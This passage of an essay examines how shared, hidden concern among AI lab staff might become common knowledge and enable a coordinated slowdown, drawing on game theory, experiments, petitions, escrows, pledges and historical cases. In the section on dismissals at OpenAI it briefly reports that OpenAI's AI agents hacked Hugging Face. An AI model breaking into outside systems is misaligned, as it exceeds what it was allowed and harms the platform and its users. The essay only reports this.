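Suppose North and South stop exchanging confirmations, and a regulator who has seen the test results sends each of them one warning. Each warning has a 10% chance of getting lost. A lab that receives its warning knows about the danger and is 90% sure that the other lab has received one too. When both warnings arrive, the danger is therefore common 90%-belief. Since 90% is well above 57%, each lab can pace when it receives its warning if it expects the other to do the same. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* uses a mediator like this and finds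 that the players can coordinate if few enough messages fail. In this example, they could coordinate if each warning had less than a 43% chance of getting lost.

One unconfirmed warning from the regulator works better than a thousand confirmations because it leaves each lab fairly sure of what the other knows. The exchange of confirmations always ends with a message from one lab that is slightly more likely than not to have been lost. In the email game, the danger is never common *p*-belief for any *p* above 47%.

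The arrangement with the regulator is not perfectly safe. If there is a danger, there is an 18% chance that only one lab will get the warning and so pace alone. Common *p*-belief also makes it reasonable for both labs to pace, but doesn't guarantee that they will. If each expected the other to ignore the warning, both would race.

In a large group, it is unrealistic to require everyone to be confident about everyone else. Suppose ten researchers all get an email with the survey result, and each has a 90% chance of reading it. A researcher who has read it can be only 39% sure that all nine others have, but 99.9% sure that at least five have. That is enough confidence for her to speak up if she needs only five allies.

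Some philosophers doubt that people ever have even an approximation of common knowledge. Paternotte, in *Being realistic about common knowledge*, argues that the existing definitions are either too demanding for people with limited minds or too weak to describe what they know. His own definition, which adapts Lewis's, is equivalent to a probabilistic form of common belief. If he is right, premise 4 requires only ordinary reasoning and an event that leaves people confident enough about one another's beliefs.

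### What people do in experiments

*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known experiments on this question. Participants imagined being butchers or bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. The butcher would make hot dogs only if the price was high enough. One group of participants learned from a messenger that the price was high, but not whether their partner had heard. A second group learned that their partner had heard too, and a third also learned that their partner knew they had heard. The last group learned that a loudspeaker had announced the price to everyone.

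The table compares their results with those of a 2019 replication. The original figures are approximate and come from the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) and the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*. The replication figures come from FORRT's *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, an entry in a database of replications.

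| What a participant knew | Chose to work together, 2014 | Chose to work together, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The price | 10–15% | 39% |
| Also that the partner knew it | About 50% | 43% |
| Also that the partner knew that she knew it | About 50% | 55% |
| That a loudspeaker had announced it | 85–90% | 70% |

Both the original experiments and the replication support the claim that people are more willing to take a risk together after a public announcement than after a private message. But the difference between private and common knowledge was at least 70 percentage points in the original experiments and only 31 in the replication, which excluded 345 participants and kept 247. The true effect may therefore be considerably smaller than it was in the original experiments.

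*Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game* reports a larger pair of studies, with 4,111 participants, in which enough people in a group had to contribute for everyone to benefit. People were more likely to contribute when the amount the group needed was common knowledge than when each knew it privately. This is closer to the situation of lab staff, who may need many colleagues to act with them. But all these experiments made public a fact about the game. A lab employee would also have to believe what an announcement implied about her colleagues, and might still fear her manager.

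Participants could also have responded to the loudspeaker without thinking about what others knew. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested this more directly. They showed 57 people cartoons in which two security guards saw a student spill coffee, either in full view of each other or while hidden from each other. Participants then read a sentence with 18 levels of "she knows that I'm aware that she realizes" and judged whether one guard would be justified in believing it. When the guards had been in full view, 89.5% said he would, compared with 17.5% when they had been hidden. People seem to grasp, without working through the levels, that an open event supports common knowledge.

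People are much worse at noticing when common knowledge is missing. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) had pairs of people play colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each player knew only their own arrival time and chose between the canteen and the office. Both did best if they met in the canteen, but anyone arriving at 9:00 or later had to go to the office, and the penalty was very large if the two players made different choices.

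Someone who arrives at 8:50 should go to the office, because her colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 should therefore worry that her colleague will arrive at 8:50 and go to the office. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival, back to the first bus. Two players who always chose the office would have kept at least $9.80 of their $10. But hardly anyone reasoned this way, and players who arrived at 8:30 or earlier were very confident that the canteen was safe. The 680 online participants kept an average of $2.36, and just over half lost everything.

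Real people therefore act on a little shared knowledge, where Rubinstein's players would hold back. This often works but can do harm when it fails. Executives at two labs who had exchanged a few private assurances might feel certain of each other, and one lab might then slow down while the other didn't.

### Rituals and audiences

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies help people coordinate by creating common knowledge. People could learn who the king is from a messenger, but at a coronation they also see thousands of others learning it, so each can expect the others to obey. Chwe made a similar point about inward-facing circles, in which everyone can see that everyone else is paying attention.

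Chwe also applied the idea to advertising. Apple introduced the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. A new kind of computer is more useful if many other people buy it, and viewers knew that millions of others were watching the same advertisement. Chwe found that companies selling such products tended to advertise on popular programmes and paid more per viewer to do so. This is consistent with buyers caring who else has seen an advertisement, though popular programmes may also attract viewers who are more valuable for other reasons.

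An open letter can work in a similar way, because each signatory can see the other names and knows that the others can see hers. John Schulman gave a similar reason for signing the July request. But a letter is worse than a ceremony at showing who has noticed it, because an employee who reads it at home can't see whether her colleagues have too. Press coverage or a discussion at a company meeting would help.

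### How dissent spreads

Public dissent often grows without an announcement, as people see others act and then join them. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Granovetter modelled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. At that number, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, and someone with a threshold of 60 needs 60 others to act first.

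Suppose each of a lab's 100 employees would sign an internal petition for a slower pace once enough others had signed. The number each needs, their threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 signs, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1. Their two signatures are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and the process continues until all 100 have signed.

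Now suppose a second lab is the same except that the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2. The first person signs, but nobody is willing to be second, so the petition ends with one signature. The average thresholds at the two labs differ by only 0.01, but a manager who saw only the petitions would conclude that the whole staff was in revolt at the first lab and that there was one malcontent at the second.

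Two researchers may want a slower pace equally strongly but have different thresholds for acting. One may act once 5 others have, while the other waits for 60 because she has a mortgage to pay or a work visa to lose. A survey showing that 80% of staff want a slower pace would therefore not show whether any of them would act.

Nobody in the lab with the stalled petition has a threshold above 99, so all 100 people would be willing to sign if the other 99 did. The petition stalled because they were waiting for one another. If their thresholds were common knowledge, they could all sign at once, provided each expected the others to do the same.

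In his work on preference falsification, Timur Kuran explained where thresholds come from and why they change. In his account, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for what she says in public against the discomfort of hiding what she thinks. As more people speak out, punishment becomes less likely. Her threshold is the point at which speaking out becomes easier than staying silent. It falls if she becomes more worried about AI or if her employer becomes more tolerant.

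A small private change can therefore have a large public effect. In the lab with the stalled petition, if a frightening test result lowered one employee's threshold from 2 to 1, all 100 people would sign. If it instead lowered another employee's threshold from 70 to 50, nothing visible would happen. Kuran also noted that once dissent becomes popular, people who never shared it have a reason to pretend they did. If the petition succeeded, some of the later signers might also be hiding their real views.

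In Susanne Lohmann's model, which she applied to the 1989 demonstrations in Leipzig, people who stay at home learn from a protest by comparing its size with what they expected and considering who took part. They learn more from protests by moderates than from protests by extremists, who would have turned up anyway. Suppose a lab's employees expect 20 well-known campaigners to attend a meeting about slowing down. If only those 20 come, the others learn almost nothing. If 80 come, including many engineers with no history of activism, the others learn that concern extends well beyond the campaigners.

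In Granovetter's model, people join simply because enough others have, while in Lohmann's, turnout can also change what people think about the issue. An employee like Dana, who isn't worried about AI, might start to worry because 60 sensible engineers gave up an evening to complain about it.

Other models explain why dissent may not spread even when nearly everyone would welcome it. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) simulated a population in which a few fanatics sincerely support a norm and the vast majority privately reject it. People in the majority can give in to pressure to comply and can also pressure others, so some end up enforcing a norm they reject. Some participants in Willer and colleagues' later experiments similarly criticised a dissenter after giving in to the group themselves.

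In the simulations, this depended on how much of the population each person could see. The fanatics were too few to start a cascade of enforcement when everyone could see everyone else. But when people could see only their neighbours, a small group of fanatics could look like a local majority, and enforcement could spread from there to the whole population. Adding a few links between distant people made such a spread less likely. If the model applies to AI labs, an unpopular norm of enthusiasm for racing would survive most easily in a company whose teams rarely talk to one another. But the model's rules are simple, and no one has shown that such a norm exists in any lab.

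### Surprises and disappointments

These models explain past surprises better than they predict new ones. After dissent spreads suddenly or a protest fails, it is always possible to find a set of thresholds that would have produced that outcome. Kuran accepted that his theory implied that revolutions are hard to foresee, because people hide the preferences an observer would need to know. This plausibly explains failed predictions, but it also makes the theory hard to refute.

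Researchers could ask lab staff how many colleagues would have to sign a petition before they would. The answers might show roughly how far support could spread, but people may not know their own thresholds, and in Granovetter's example an error of one in a single person's threshold is the difference between 100 signatures and one. The problem may be less severe in practice, since people don't follow fixed rules. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the outcome less sensitive to exact thresholds. In the lab with the stalled petition, one person signing on a whim would be enough to restart it. Macy and Evtushenko also looked at groups that act together unexpectedly even though their members have only a weak interest in the outcome, so a long list of signatures doesn't prove strong feeling.

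Publicity can also reveal that few people agree. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, only about 35% chose a slower pace of progress. Reading that figure aloud at a conference would have made it common knowledge that most of the field did not want to slow down. Worried researchers who had hoped for a hidden majority would have had less reason to speak up, and their opponents could have quoted the figure against them.

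An attempt to reveal agreement can discourage people even when they do agree. Suppose all 100 employees at an AI company want a slower pace, but only one signs a petition for it because the rest are waiting for someone else to sign second. Those 99 may each conclude that nobody besides the signer wants to slow down. They would then be more mistaken about one another than before, and everyone would know that everyone else had seen the petition fail.

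## Secret ballots, verified signatures and conditional pledges

The petition with one signature stalled because each employee had to decide in public whether to sign next. Other ways of collecting opinions spare people from going first, but they differ in what they reveal. Asha thinks she is alone, so she needs to learn what her colleagues think, while Ben already knows that and needs to learn what they would do.

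### Ballots and checked signatures

In a secret ballot, every employee gets one vote, an outsider counts the votes without knowing who cast them, and everyone sees the totals. Suppose 700 of a lab's 1,000 staff vote, 490 for a slower pace and 210 against. Everyone, including the managers, learns both numbers. If 490 people signed a petition instead, everyone would still know nothing about the other 510.

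Published totals can reveal how individuals voted in a small group, though the risk is low in a large one. If a team of six votes 6–0, everybody's vote is exposed. If it votes 5–1, a manager who cast the only "no" knows that all five of her staff voted "yes". The counter should therefore publish totals only for the whole lab or for large departments.

A secret ballot could show Asha that most of her colleagues agree with her, but not which ones to approach. Ben would learn only that people will tick a box in private.

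With verified signatures, an organiser checks that each signer works at a lab, then publishes either the signer's name or just her employer. Readers learn that a real employee agreed, and the named signers can find one another. An anonymous signer depends on the organiser to keep her name secret, and she can also reveal who she is by adding a comment that mentions her job.

### Names held until enough people sign

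*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed a way to protect people who are afraid to be the first to complain. Its main example was sexual harassment at universities. A student who accuses a professor alone may find that nobody believes her, so each victim waits for another to speak. Economists call this the penguin problem, after hungry penguins that crowd at the edge of the ice because none wants to be the first to jump in when there may be a killer whale in the water.

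With an escrow, the student gives her complaint to a trusted intermediary, who keeps it secret until another complaint about the same professor arrives and then forwards both. She knows that hers won't be forwarded alone, even if she can't tell whether it was the first.

An escrow for a statement about AI could hold employees' signatures until 100 had arrived, then publish all the names at once. Until then, only the organiser would know who had signed. Managers would be able to see the published names, but each signer would be one of at least 100. The main risks are that someone hacks the list, or that a manager gets people to sign in bad faith to expose the other signers. The second risk is much smaller with a threshold of 100 signatures than with a threshold of two, where it is serious.

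Many signatures held in escrow may never be released. In a simulation by Ayres and Unkovic, each harasser had between one and four victims, 10% of whom would complain openly without an escrow. Adding an escrow raised the average harasser's chance of facing an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. But nearly 75% of the complaints in escrow went unmatched when the trigger was two complaints, and raising the trigger to three increased that share to 97.1%. Ayres and Unkovic got their inputs by informally asking professors and students for plausible values, so the exact figures mean little. A lab also has far more potential signers than a harasser has victims.

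An escrow can reduce openness. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70% of victims would complain openly without an escrow, adding one slightly lowered the chance of an investigation, because some of those victims used it and their complaints stayed hidden. Most of the lab employees who signed the July 2026 request did so by name, so an escrow for a similar request might hide some people who would otherwise have signed openly.

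Ayres and Unkovic also considered letting each person choose her own trigger. They decided against this, partly because it would be hard to explain, but it would fix the stalled petition. In that lab, one person would sign alone and two people would each sign if two others did. An escrow holding all three names on those terms could release them together. The person who needed three others would then sign, and so on up to 100.

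### Promises that bind only together

An escrow controls when information comes out, while an assurance contract controls when a promise becomes binding. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates this with a town that must build a dike to hold back a flood. The table shows one resident's outcome under each arrangement. The bonus of 20 is invented, and the other numbers are Tabarrok's.

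| Arrangement | Others refuse, she helps | Others refuse, she refuses | Others help, she helps | Others help, she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −100 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people agree | 0 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone agrees | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| The same, with a bonus of 20 if too few agree | 20 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Without a contract, she does better by refusing, whatever the others do. If work starts only when enough people agree, she no longer risks wasting her effort, but she still gains 50 by leaving the job to her neighbours. If everyone has to agree, she can't leave it to them, because the work won't start without her.

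Even then, the town may flood. If agreeing takes a little trouble, such as a walk to the town hall, she won't bother when she expects others to refuse. Her neighbours may stay at home for the same reason, and their pessimism then proves correct, which is Ben's problem.

Tabarrok's solution is a bonus that someone outside the group pays to everyone who agreed if too few others did. Each person then gains by agreeing, whatever she expects the others to do. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which contracts with such a bonus increased the provision of public goods. Tabarrok reported in August 2026 that the contracts had also worked in his own experiments with them. One critic argues in *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* that the contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify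 many people who value the good highly enough.

Paying AI researchers a bonus if a conditional pledge fails would probably be a bad idea. Someone with no intention of stopping work could sign, expecting the pledge to fail, and collect the money. The number of signatures would then be a poor measure of how many people were willing to stop.

### A pledge to stop work

In May 2026 a post on LessWrong, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, combined several of these devices. Each researcher would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier lab made the same promise. The author left both numbers open. Researchers could keep the promise by taking leave, by walking out against company policy, or by coming to work and doing only safety research. The author took the idea partly from biologists' agreement not to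 create mirror life.

A survey would first ask lab staff whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what was stopping them. If enough were willing, a website would collect pledges under real names and check where each person worked. It would keep the names secret until the trigger was met, but would publish the number of pledges at each lab under labels such as "Org. A".

The labels would protect signers by hiding which lab each group of pledges came from, but signers need that information. A researcher might see that Org. C had 125 pledges without knowing whether Org. C was her own lab. She would learn that many people in the industry were willing to stop, but not whether her colleagues were.

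If the website named the labs, running totals could expose individuals. Ayres and Unkovic point out that a professor who saw the law school's complaint total rise by one soon after an incident might realize that his victim had accused him, but he would learn very little from the same rise in a whole university's total. They recommend publishing totals on fixed dates and only for large groups, which would make sense for labs too.

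The simplest way to verify a researcher's employment is to send a code to her work email, but her employer may be able to read it. She could send a payslip instead, but the organisers would then hold a document linking her to the pledge. The author saw no risk-free way to verify employment. The survey has the same difficulty, and would probably also need approval from a research ethics board, which would ask how the organisers would protect people's identities.

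A researcher who walked out could lose her job. Even if she kept it, she might not have enough savings to go months without pay. An employee on an H-1B, a US visa for skilled workers, would have 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor. The post cites an estimate that about two thirds of top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad, mostly in China and India, though some of those people have since become citizens or permanent residents.

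**Chinese labs.** The author initially listed Alibaba and DeepSeek among the labs, but acknowledged that their staff might face government scrutiny and consequences worse than losing a job. Because every lab has to reach *N*, the least willing lab decides the outcome. Suppose each of five American labs has an 80% chance of reaching *N*, and each of two Chinese labs has a 20% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that all seven reach it is about 1%. Leaving out the Chinese labs raises this to 33%, but some Americans would then refuse to sign because they fear a Chinese lead. A stoppage shorter than the American lead might be acceptable without the Chinese labs.

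Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers walk out for six months. If all researchers contribute equally, the lab loses 10% of six months' work, or about 18 days. If AI does half of the research and carries on without them, the loss is about 9 days. One commenter suggested that progress may depend more on resources than on researchers. The author replied that people generally thought the labs still needed their researchers, but agreed that the time when a walkout could have a major effect might be ending. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code, though somebody still had to decide what it should work on. A walkout by the few people who run the largest training runs could cause a much longer delay than these averages.

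The author also hoped that a walkout would draw the attention of the public and governments, regardless of how many days of work the labs lost. A hundred researchers giving up their pay would be hard for politicians to ignore.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

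OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the hack. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals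 would discourage open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, since OpenAI hasn't said exactly what the three did wrong. Neither side says OpenAI fired them for signing a statement or asking for a slower pace, so the case is weak evidence about what would happen to someone who did either. But an employee deciding whether to sign still has to guess whose account to believe. She has little to fear under OpenAI's account as long as she shares nothing confidential, but if she believes the researchers, she may doubt that she can tell in advance what the company will punish.

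An escrow would not have protected the three, because OpenAI already knew who they were and what their work involved. It might protect colleagues who became more cautious afterwards. Suppose 300 people at a lab want a slower pace, and 150 of them would sign a public statement. If a dismissal frightens 60 of the 150 out of signing, only 90 will sign, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI and all 300 would still vote for a slower pace in a secret ballot.

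### How much to ask, and how many names to wait for

A weak request attracts more names but reveals less about what people would give up. Suppose 700 of a lab's 1,000 staff would ask the government to prepare for a slowdown, 350 would ask all labs to slow down now, and 60 would stop work for three months if enough others did. An organiser who wanted a long list would choose the first request. A politician who saw the list would not know whether 60 or 600 of the signatories would stop work on those terms. A secret ballot could ask all three questions and publish all three totals.

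A high trigger gives signers more protection, since a lab can replace five people more easily than 300. But if only 60 people are willing to stop work, a trigger of 100 keeps all of them hidden. A high trigger can also mean that signers risk too little for the pledge to mean much. If stopping work would cost a researcher $100,000 and she thinks there is a 1% chance that the trigger will be met, her promise costs her $1,000 on average. The LessWrong author argued that even an untriggered pledge would be a stronger statement than an open letter, because signers would be offering to make a sacrifice, but that is true only if they thought they might have to make it.

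The author also saw some value in failure, as evidence that researchers are reluctant to act and that governments therefore can't leave the industry to regulate itself. But a low total could mean that staff distrusted the website or were worried about their visas, and their colleagues might conclude, as with the stalled petition, that nobody cares.

The preliminary survey would reduce this danger by helping the organisers choose a trigger they could expect to reach. They could also hide each lab's total until it reached 50. Staff would then know only that fewer than 50 people had signed, which is less discouraging than a public count stuck at three. But those waiting for others to sign first would miss the encouragement of seeing the count climb from 10 to 40.

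## Historical cases of hidden agreement made public

Frontier labs have not yet slowed down together, so the evidence on whether people can coordinate once their shared concern is common knowledge (premise 5) comes mostly from outside AI. Hockey players, Chinese parents, East German citizens, biologists and nuclear scientists have all faced some version of this problem. For each group, we can ask whether people privately agreed, whether they underestimated how many others did, how the agreement became public, and what else could explain the outcome. The second question is the hardest to answer, because almost nobody at the time asked people to guess what the others thought.

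### Hockey players without helmets

In 1969 an opponent's stick fractured the skull of Teddy Green, a professional ice hockey player. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) quotes *Newsweek* on why players still didn't wear helmets. Some were vain, many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared that opponents would ridicule them. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He thought most players felt the same way and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one.

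If he was right, the agreement wasn't hidden, and a poll would have told him little. He was like Ben, the imaginary employee who knows what his colleagues think but doesn't expect them to act. The Taipei Times (2005) reports that players almost always favoured a compulsory rule in secret ballots, but it gives no figures.

Whether the players needed a rule depended on why they went without helmets. If a helmet made a player slightly slower, he would do better without one whatever the others did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If he feared only ridicule, he would have no reason to go without one once enough others wore helmets, as in an assurance game. Schelling distinguishes more generally between improvements that last once people expect them and improvements that need enforcement.

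A rule can also change what an action means. Schelling points out that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, investors might see a lab as weak if it slowed down voluntarily, but not if the law made every lab slow down.

The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, but only for newly signed players. About 70% of players already wore them, so the rule completed a change well under way. Younger players had grown up wearing helmets, and serious injuries had probably changed some minds. The case shows that people can know they agree and still want a rule, but it is weaker evidence that they needed one to change their behavior.

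### The pledge against footbinding

For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bent their young daughters' toes under their feet and bandaged them tightly, to produce feet about four inches long. The process was extremely painful and left women largely housebound. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) argues that the practice lasted because parents thought their daughters could not marry well without it. A family that stopped alone might leave its daughter without a husband, even if all its neighbours disliked footbinding too.

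A missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese people thought footbinding useless but conformed for the sake of a proper marriage. Nobody measured how common this view was or whether people underestimated it. Mackie's theory doesn't require that they underestimated it, since parents could have been right that other families would reject a bride with natural feet.

People misjudged how quickly footbinding could end. In the 1890s, reform-minded Chinese women agreed that it was useless but thought people could give it up only "by degrees". In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of women with bound feet fell from 94% in 1899 to zero in 1919, according to figures Mackie cites.

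Missionaries founded the first society against footbinding in 1874, for their converts. Members made a pledge, modelled on the American pledge to give up alcohol, not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons made the promise about daughters much less risky. If 50 families signed, each with one son and one daughter, every daughter would have 49 possible husbands outside her own family. Breaking the pledge would also damage a family's honour, because its neighbours had heard the family make it.

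Mackie explains the pledge with two thresholds. The first is how many families must join before members are better off than when everyone practised footbinding, despite having fewer families to marry into. The second, often larger, is how many must join before even families outside the group do better by stopping. Once the second threshold is passed, the practice should collapse without further pledges. Information about the harm of footbinding can lower both thresholds, because families who think the practice is more harmful will accept a smaller choice of spouses to avoid it.

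This would explain why imperial bans failed in 1665 and 1847, while a 1912 ban succeeded in many places. By 1912 reformers had campaigned for decades, and a society founded in Shanghai in 1897 had begun a movement that eventually attracted 300,000 members. But pledges didn't always work, and some earlier Chinese societies collapsed because of local opposition.

The pledges may also have mattered less than Mackie thought. Hill Gates surveyed Chinese women about footbinding and found that they almost never remembered receiving propaganda against it. Footbinding was more common where girls could do useful work sitting at home, such as making textiles, and Gates argued that it declined as cheap factory goods replaced their work. Mackie replied that the reformers could have influenced rural families indirectly. That is possible, but 300,000 people were less than 0.1% of China's population of roughly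 400 million. The case is therefore better evidence that a pledge could protect the families who signed it than that pledges ended footbinding across China.

Another possible explanation is that Chinese society was modernising. Mackie objects that the main changes in marriage came decades later, and that footbinding was spreading among poorer families in the 1860s as more of them could afford it.

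In a 1996 article, Mackie used the theory to suggest that similar pledges could help end female genital mutilation in Africa. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, about 60% thought the practice should be abolished, but 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. In 1998, Mackie learned that villages in Senegal had invented their own pledge without knowing about his article, and that other villages were adopting the idea. This prediction is more persuasive evidence for the theory than an explanation fitted to past events, although villages that chose to pledge may already have been unusually ready to change.

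### Leipzig in 1989

East Germans had seen the dangers of open protest in June 1953, when the authorities violently suppressed a revolt that 500,000 people had joined (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). There were no more mass demonstrations until 1989. On 4 September that year, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, about 1,200 people gathered at a Leipzig church with banners calling for an open country. By 6 November, the city's Monday demonstrations had grown to more than 300,000 people, and the Berlin Wall fell three days later.

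Kuran's account of these revolutions, *Now out of Never*, is close to the argument about the AI race. East Europeans hid their opposition to their governments, and so "misled everyone, including themselves" about whether an uprising could succeed. Their governments looked invincible partly because so few people complained. Kuran's account fits how the protests grew and how much they surprised people, but it is hard to check because there are no reliable surveys from before the protests of what East Germans thought their neighbours believed.

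Some of the best evidence comes from a survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990. In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern report that many respondents thought their own participation had made a difference. Opp later argued that protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If so, excessive optimism may have helped them as much as correcting excessive pessimism. Lohmann objects that respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, so their memories of what they had expected were unreliable.

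Lohmann also shows why people might suddenly rebel without having misjudged one another. Suppose ten people would each gain 1 if a regime fell, and it will fall if at least three of them protest. Each person would lose a random amount between 0 and 1 by protesting, and knows only her own loss. If everyone expects nobody else to protest, staying at home makes sense. If each person instead expects the others to protest whenever their loss would be below 0.28, following the same rule makes sense for her too. Each person then has a 28% chance of protesting, and the regime has about a 57% chance of falling.

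They dislike the regime to the same degree in both cases, and their expectations about one another are correct in both. If AI staff are in a similar position, a visible first action might matter more than learning how many of them are worried.

The outcome in 1989 has several other explanations. The New York Review of Books notes that Germans and Hungarians often credit the Hungarian reformers who opened their border and let East Germans escape. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was also unwilling to use troops to save the East German government the way Moscow had in 1953. Kopstein, in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany*, calls the usual story of intellectuals mobilising society "essentially a whig history" and gives more attention to workers' resistance.

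The authorities' restraint on 9 October was especially important. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig that night, and *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* reports that neither the government nor the army tried to crack down. If they had fired on the crowd, the protests might have ended as they did in 1953, no matter how many people privately agreed with the marchers. This matters for premise 5 because revealing agreement may have contributed to the change, but the change also depended on what people with power were willing to do.

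### Biologists and dangerous experiments

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium. The virus can cause tumours in rodents, and relatives of the bacterium live in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Berg asked other scientists what they thought, then postponed the experiment.

The worry spread as methods for combining DNA from different species improved. Biologists at a 1973 conference voted by a large majority to send the US National Academy of Sciences a letter about the risks, and by a much smaller majority to publish it. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments, including those that would put genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not naturally have them. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

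About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed continuing the restrictions, and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, was also sceptical. But when Berg asked for a show of hands at the end, only a few people opposed a plan that let most experiments resume with precautions matched to their risks. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the research it funded.

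The votes made agreement visible, and the result may have surprised people who had heard the critics speak. But there is little sign that a large group had long been hiding its concern. The experiments were new, and people formed their opinions as they learned about them. Pollack's call to Berg is an example of persuasion, and Watson changed his mind in the other direction. Fear of outside control may also have contributed to the agreement. On the evening before the vote, lawyers warned participants that they could be legally liable for accidents.

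Mirror life is a more recent example of persuasion. Many of the molecules in living things have a particular handedness, and a mirror organism would be made of their mirror images. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread and kill people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up after learning about the danger.

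Adamala's decision did not come from finding out that her colleagues secretly agreed with her. Most biologists had probably never considered the question, and the authors published a technical report of about 300 pages to explain why they should. The warning then helped other researchers and funders see where their colleagues stood.

Scientists discussed the risks further at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror life. The scientists have found it harder to agree on which earlier steps to restrict. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and most research on them isn't meant to produce a living cell. This restraint is encouraging, but it has been fairly easy so far. The 38 scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody had to abandon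 a product or give up a lead to a rival who was about to finish.

These two cases suggest that an AI company's staff might come to favour slowing down even if they were not secretly worried before. If so, good arguments and new test results could matter more than a survey revealing their existing opinions.

### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the American atomic bomb project, voted in July 1945 on how to use the new weapon. Their colleague Arthur Compton had asked the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, to poll them. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 secret ballots:

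| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way to bring a prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
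| Demonstrate the bomb publicly, but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep developments as secret as possible, and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

About two thirds of the eligible academic staff voted. Even if all the non-voters had wanted the most effective military use, fewer than half of the eligible staff would have supported it. So most of them privately agreed that the United States should try something else first. We don't know whether the scientists underestimated this agreement, because the poll didn't measure what they thought their colleagues believed.

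The same votes could support very different summaries. *Unexpected Opposition* reports that someone presented them as showing that 87% favoured some sort of military use. The first three options do total 87%, but 72% of voters had chosen options that required a demonstration and a new chance to surrender before full use. The phrase "military demonstration in Japan" was also unclear, and some voters may have imagined an attack on a military base while others imagined an explosion over empty land. A poll of lab staff about "slowing AI" could be misrepresented just as easily.

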